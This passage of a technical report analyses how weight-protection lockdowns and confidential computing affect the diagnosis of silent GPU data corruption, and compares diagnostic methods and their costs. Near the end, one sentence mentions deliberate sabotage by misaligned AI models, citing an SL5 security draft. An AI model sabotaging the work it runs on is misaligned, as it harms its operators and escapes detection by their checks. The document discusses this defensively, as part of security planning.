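Waiting is the other large source of slowdown. After each token, the CPU copies the result from the GPU, normally while preparing the next step. With the mode on, the program can be forced to wait for that small copy to finish. SGLang, the software in NVIDIA's test, avoids the delay by giving the copy to a separate worker thread. This helps explain why adapted software loses so much less performance.

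Larger batches and longer prompts reduce the relative slowdown because the GPU does more work per command. With Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, the time per token more than doubled for a single short request but rose by only 49 percent for 32 long ones.

Verma and Drean also found larger slowdowns on Blackwell than on Hopper. They partly blame the loss of multicast, which lets the NVLink switches add up results from several GPUs and which they believe Hopper keeps. This explanation is doubtful because NVIDIA's 2025 documents list the multicast commands as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too, unless a later driver restored them. The measured increase in the time to start a kernel, about 3.5 times on Blackwell and twice on Hopper, is better evidence of why Blackwell slows down more.

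Blackwell GPUs could greatly reduce the overhead of encryption between the CPU and GPU. They can encrypt data directly on the link, without the bounce buffer, if the CPU and software support it. In June 2026, Verma and Drean were still waiting for that support in the Linux kernel and elsewhere.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode slows some error checks. Checks like those in ByteDance's Aegis may need extra kernels, and each separate kernel launch takes several times as long in this mode. A tool that copies a hash to the CPU after every operation would be slower still, because each copy could delay the next operation. Engineers could reduce both delays by including the checks in a CUDA graph and copying the results in batches, but nobody appears to have published measurements of such checks with the mode on.

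## Which diagnostic steps need deep access, and what a lockdown costs

A lockdown is any restriction on diagnostic tools or staff access made to protect model weights. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is one form. An owner can also limit who logs in to a server, which programs run there and how much data leaves it.

The table compares nine diagnostic steps. "Owner" means whoever holds the weights, and "operator" means whoever runs the servers. They can be the same company.

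| Step | Access needed | Are weights present? | Who runs it | What replaces it under lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading error counts | Telemetry | On the GPU, but not in the readings | Operator | Little changes; the management controller or the owner's software reports them |
| Stress test on a drained GPU | Host | Not after a wipe | Operator | The same test after a wipe |
| Vendor diagnostics | Host, with the GPU out of service | Not after a wipe | Operator, with the system maker's guidance | The same tests, if security settings let them load |
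| Profiling a slow machine | Host, and usually workload | Yes | Owner | Timings from the training software; speed tests on drained servers |
| Checks inside the job | Workload | Yes | Owner | The same checks, approved in advance, with only short reports leaving |
| Replay | Workload | Yes | Owner | Replay inside the protected machine, or a copy with synthetic values |
| Dumping tensors | Workload | Yes, and data leaves the GPU | Owner | Hashes that software compares inside |
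| Firmware updates and resets | Host | Until the reset clears them | Operator | Signed firmware on a drained server, then new attestation |
| Returning a part | Physical access and logs | Not in the part, but possibly in the evidence | Operator and manufacturer | A wiped part with test logs, or no return |

### What survives a lockdown

Error counts need the least access. According to Lenovo's *Collecting log data*, an administrator can download a server's event logs, sensor status and inventory through its management controller. This doesn't involve the model, but the management network that carries the readings still needs protection. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, lists management networks among the routes by which stolen weights could leave a data center.

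Error counts are a poor guide to silent data corruption, however. On ByteDance's defective GPUs, they had no connection with the wrong results.

Stress tests and vendor diagnostics also work under a lockdown, because they run on drained GPUs. But they miss most of the defective GPUs that have already passed such tests once, and they can identify the wrong GPU as defective. Zheng and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostics identified the right GPU in only 60 percent of cases. That figure seems to cover only the 30 percent of defective GPUs that the diagnostics detected. If so, the diagnostics detected and correctly located about 18 percent of all defective GPUs.

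Replays and checks inside the job find more defective GPUs than other methods, but they need access to the workload. Only someone allowed to handle the weights can run them, so under a lockdown the owner has to do this work.

Losing tensor dumps matters much less, because few operators could dump every tensor even without a lockdown. When Zheng and colleagues did so while training a model with 50 billion weights, the job took more than 1,600 times as long.

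Profiling is harder to replace, but operators can find some slow machines without accessing the model. NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026) recommends measuring communication speed between pairs of servers. If servers A and B are slow together, the operator pairs A with C and B with D. If only A and C are slow, A is probably at fault. ByteDance has also used its replay system, SDCHunter, to find slow machines.

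Firmware updates remain possible under lockdown, but a security review can delay them. A one-month delay to an improvement as large as Meta's at Prometheus would cause about 20 extra interruptions on 10,000 GPUs.

### What security guidance asks for

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it, and the top three affect diagnosis most.

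| Level | Attackers | Relevant measures | Likely effect on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; several people authorize sensitive actions | No free use of debuggers on the real model |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output; no third-party access; confidential computing where available | Vendor engineers can't investigate the live system; tensor dumps can't leave |
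| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | No external diagnostic device, even for a critical production fault |

The last example is RAND's own illustration of putting security above availability.

The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. The measures that would reduce productivity most were among the most controversial.

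Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turn the highest level into detailed draft rules:

- Systems with direct access to the weights run in isolated "Weight Enclaves", which execute only tested and signed code. Interactive coding is forbidden there.
- Two people with the highest clearance must be present in the secure area. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort.
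- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.
- AI chips accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer.

The ban on interactive coding would change how engineers look for faults. NVIDIA's debugging guide describes the usual method as attaching a debugger and collecting as much data as possible until the program crashes. ByteDance's engineers isolate faults through repeated small tests. Under the draft rules, every new test program would first need testing and a signature.

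An owner could avoid much of this delay by getting one configurable diagnostic tool approved before anything fails. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can combine individually approved operations to extract data, so a flexible tool would need a stricter review than a fixed check.

### Why a cloud operator loses more than an owner

A company that runs its own model on its own servers can give the whole investigation to a few authorized people. The main question is whether they have enough time.

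At ByteDance's rate of silent errors, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 37 incidents a month. If each incident took two authorized people two hours, the work would total about 150 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. If each took them three working days, as manual investigations easily could, it would total about 1,800 hours, or 11 full-time jobs. Automated replay therefore makes a strict limit on staff access much easier to accept.

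When a cloud operator hosts a customer's model, the access needed to find and remove a faulty GPU is split between the two companies. The customer may see that a result is wrong, but only the operator can drain the server, run the vendor's offline tests or return the GPU, and the operator can't see the wrong result. Even a reset can depend on the operator, because on Hopper and later GPUs, a customer's virtual machine can reset the GPU only if the host software allows it, according to NVIDIA's debugging guide.

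The operator also has to decide whether to believe the customer. A mismatch could come from a bug in the customer's software, and the GPU may pass the vendor's tests. Keeping a fault history for each GPU as it moves between customers would help. If two unrelated customers' checks flag the same GPU, a defect is far more likely than two separate bugs.

The operator could agree in advance to replace any GPU that fails an approved check inside the customer's job. This would occasionally remove a healthy GPU but would give the customer most of the benefit of running its own fleet. Without such an agreement, the operator can rely only on error counts and tests on drained servers.

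### A month on 10,000 GPUs

Lei and colleagues learned of 14 defective GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, 13 of them through their Aegis checks. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, which runs for 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, would have about 2.9 defective GPUs a month.

The example compares three ways of looking for them:

- **Counts only.** The operator reads error counts and runs no tests.
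- **Vendor tests.** The operator drains and tests every GPU once, at the end of the month. Lei and colleagues report that thorough tests take several hours, and the example assumes four. It uses a recall of 25 to 30 percent, as ByteDance measured on GPUs that had mostly passed earlier screening.
- **Checks inside the job.** The owner runs checks like those in Aegis, which slow training by 0.86 percent.

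| | Counts only | Vendor tests | Checks inside the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours used | Almost none | 40,000 | 62,000 |
| Share of the month's GPU time | About 0% | 0.56% | 0.86% |
| Defective GPUs found | About 0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Defective GPUs missed | 2.9 | 2.0 to 2.2 | 0.2 |
| GPU-hours per defective GPU found | Not applicable | 46,000 to 56,000 | 23,000 |

The checks use more GPU time in total than the vendor tests, but only about half as much for each defective GPU they find. This advantage depends on the recall of the vendor tests. At the 70 percent recall that Wan and colleagues reported, the tests would find two defective GPUs at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, slightly less than the checks use.

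Vendor tests also find faults later. If defects appear at random times, a monthly test finds them 15 days late on average. Weekly tests would reduce the delay to three or four days, but they would use about 170,000 GPU-hours and still miss most of the GPUs that monthly tests miss.

The largest possible loss is discarded work. If the owner learns of a defective GPU after two weeks and decides to repeat that work, the job loses 3.4 million GPU-hours. The checks would use that much in four and a half years, so preventing one such loss in that time would make up for them. However, many hidden errors do little harm, so the owner may not need to repeat the work.

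Relying on counts alone can also waste GPU time when a fault becomes visible, because engineers can't tell from them which GPU to remove. At ByteDance's rate, this fleet would have about 0.6 visible failures a month from silent errors. Stopping the whole job for one day to search would waste 240,000 GPU-hours, nearly four months' worth of checks.

If confidential computing mode slowed work here by 3.9 percent, the average in NVIDIA's serving test, it would use about 280,000 GPU-hours a month, 4.5 times as many as the checks. Training could well slow down more.

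### Ways to test without exposing the weights

Wiping before testing is the simplest remedy, because the operator can then run any test. But the wipe may hide the fault, as a reboot did on one ByteDance GPU, so the first tests should come before any reset. One option is to unload the model, overwrite the GPU's memory and start a stress test in the same session. This would keep the GPU warm and in its current state, but the owner would have to run the test.

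A replay inside the protected machine can use the real weights, data and kernels, so it should find the most faults. If the original job also ran in confidential computing mode, the replay has the same timing and settings. The operator must provide healthy spare GPUs in that mode for comparison.

**Exporting only hashes or results.** Software inside the protected machine can compare the hashes and send out only a short report of each mismatch. Frontier models take up terabytes, which IAPS considers an advantage for defenders because large files are harder to move unnoticed. A 100-byte report is one ten-billionth of a terabyte. The owner can fix the format and number of reports, which makes them easy to inspect, but the operator usually can't reproduce the fault from a report.

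Random synthetic inputs from an arbitrary range may miss a fault, because some defective GPUs fail only for certain ranges of values. The owner could record the number format, matrix sizes and range of values in the failing operation, then generate inputs to match. If the real inputs lie between −0.02 and 0.02, for example, the synthetic ones should too. Matched inputs may still miss a fault that appears only with a particular pair of numbers or a long sequence of operations.

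ByteDance could measure how many faults synthetic inputs miss by running synthetic and real inputs on its 40 known defective GPUs. If 32 of the 40 failed with the synthetic inputs, the method's recall on similar GPUs would probably be between 65 and 90 percent. That estimate would be precise enough for ByteDance to decide whether to use the method.

**Granting temporary access.** An engineer may need to see the real data. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve operations on the weights, at least one of them with the highest clearance. The access could be limited to one server, expire after a few hours and be fully logged.

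The operator should remove the suspect machine without waiting for approval. If a job on 10,000 GPUs waits three days for permission, it wastes 720,000 GPU-hours. If the operator removes one server with eight GPUs and lets the job continue, the same wait wastes 576 GPU-hours. SDCHunter already removes the suspect machine first.

Replay inside the protected machine is the best of these remedies for an owner with its own engineers. Short reports and prompt replacement are more practical for a cloud operator, which can use synthetic tests to gather evidence for the manufacturer.

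### Returning a defective GPU

Manufacturers want evidence before they replace a part. NVIDIA usually requires a result from its field diagnostic, and operators have to ask their system maker whether and how to run it.

The return process works well for memory that has run out of repairs, because the diagnostic can confirm the failure without any model data. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, Blackwell GPUs may first be able to switch to a spare memory channel, which avoids a return.

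Silent data corruption is more difficult because the GPU may pass. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), an older guide, treats a pass as a sign of healthy hardware and a possible software problem. To continue with the return, the customer should provide:

- the application that was running
- a description of the failure and how often it occurs
- step-by-step instructions for reproducing it
- evidence that the fault follows the GPU, for example by moving it to another server

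The fault must also occur with ECC turned on. NVIDIA's 2026 debugging guide adds the software framework, version numbers and, if possible, links to the source code.

An owner may hesitate to share this material even if it contains no weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that source code, documentation and experimental systems also contain valuable technical knowledge, and that seeing a screen can be enough to learn some of it. A competitor could learn how a model works from a custom kernel or a list of matrix sizes.

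The evidence is sometimes very small. When Aegis flags a possible error in a multiplication that produces weight gradients, it saves one row of one input, one column of the other and the corresponding output value. If the row and column each contain 4,096 BF16 numbers, the saved data takes up about 16 kilobytes and includes no weights. Diagnosing other multiplications may also require a weight matrix, which would take up about 34 megabytes at 4,096 by 4,096 BF16 numbers. The owner could try replacing that matrix with synthetic values and check whether the fault still appears.

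Security settings can also block the vendor's test. In *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the owner of a small desktop system could not run the field diagnostic because Secure Boot, which lets a computer load only software with a trusted signature, rejected its driver. The owner couldn't turn Secure Boot off because the GPU fault had also disabled the display, and asked NVIDIA to accept the return without the test. Operators of large fleets should check that the diagnostic loads under their security settings before they need it.

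The owner can also keep the evidence private and scrap the GPU. If the field diagnostic missed as many faulty GPUs as the vendor tests in the example, the owner would scrap about 26 of 10,000 GPUs a year, or 0.26 percent. Many owners could accept that loss to avoid disclosing anything about their model. The wider drawback is that the manufacturer learns nothing about the fault. NVIDIA asks for evidence from GPUs that pass its tests, partly so that it can correct weaknesses in them, and the tests will continue to miss faults that owners don't report.

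### How strict the limits should be

The best argument for strict limits is that the theft of weights can't be undone. RAND points out that someone with a copy can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. After a silent error, the owner can usually go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work. Diagnostic software also tends to run with administrator rights and often comes from another company, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as other programs near the weights.

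Thiergart and colleagues list integrity and availability as security objectives alongside confidentiality. A defective GPU can damage integrity by corrupting the weights, and availability by stopping the job. Their draft also covers deliberate sabotage, including by misaligned AI models. An owner who can't investigate a wrong result may be unable to tell sabotage from a hardware fault.

*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an article from the law firm Wiley, describes draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that covers both resilient infrastructure and access. According to another RAND report, on government policy, overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. Many small firms rent their GPUs, so they would also face the division of responsibilities between cloud provider and customer.

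Strict limits on human access and outgoing data are easier to justify than a ban on checks inside the job. Such limits can place little burden on an owner if automated tools do most of the diagnosis. In the 10,000-GPU example, banning the checks would leave two or three defective GPUs undetected every month. The ban would also add little protection if the checks were fixed, signed programs that sent out only short reports.

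Future chips could reduce this conflict, but owners have to request the necessary features early. Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to negotiate security features while chips are still being designed, because manufacturers can't add them later. Their list includes memory isolation, encrypted links and tamper protection, but nothing to detect arithmetic errors. Owners could use the same negotiations to request a built-in check like the replay unit in Google's Ironwood.
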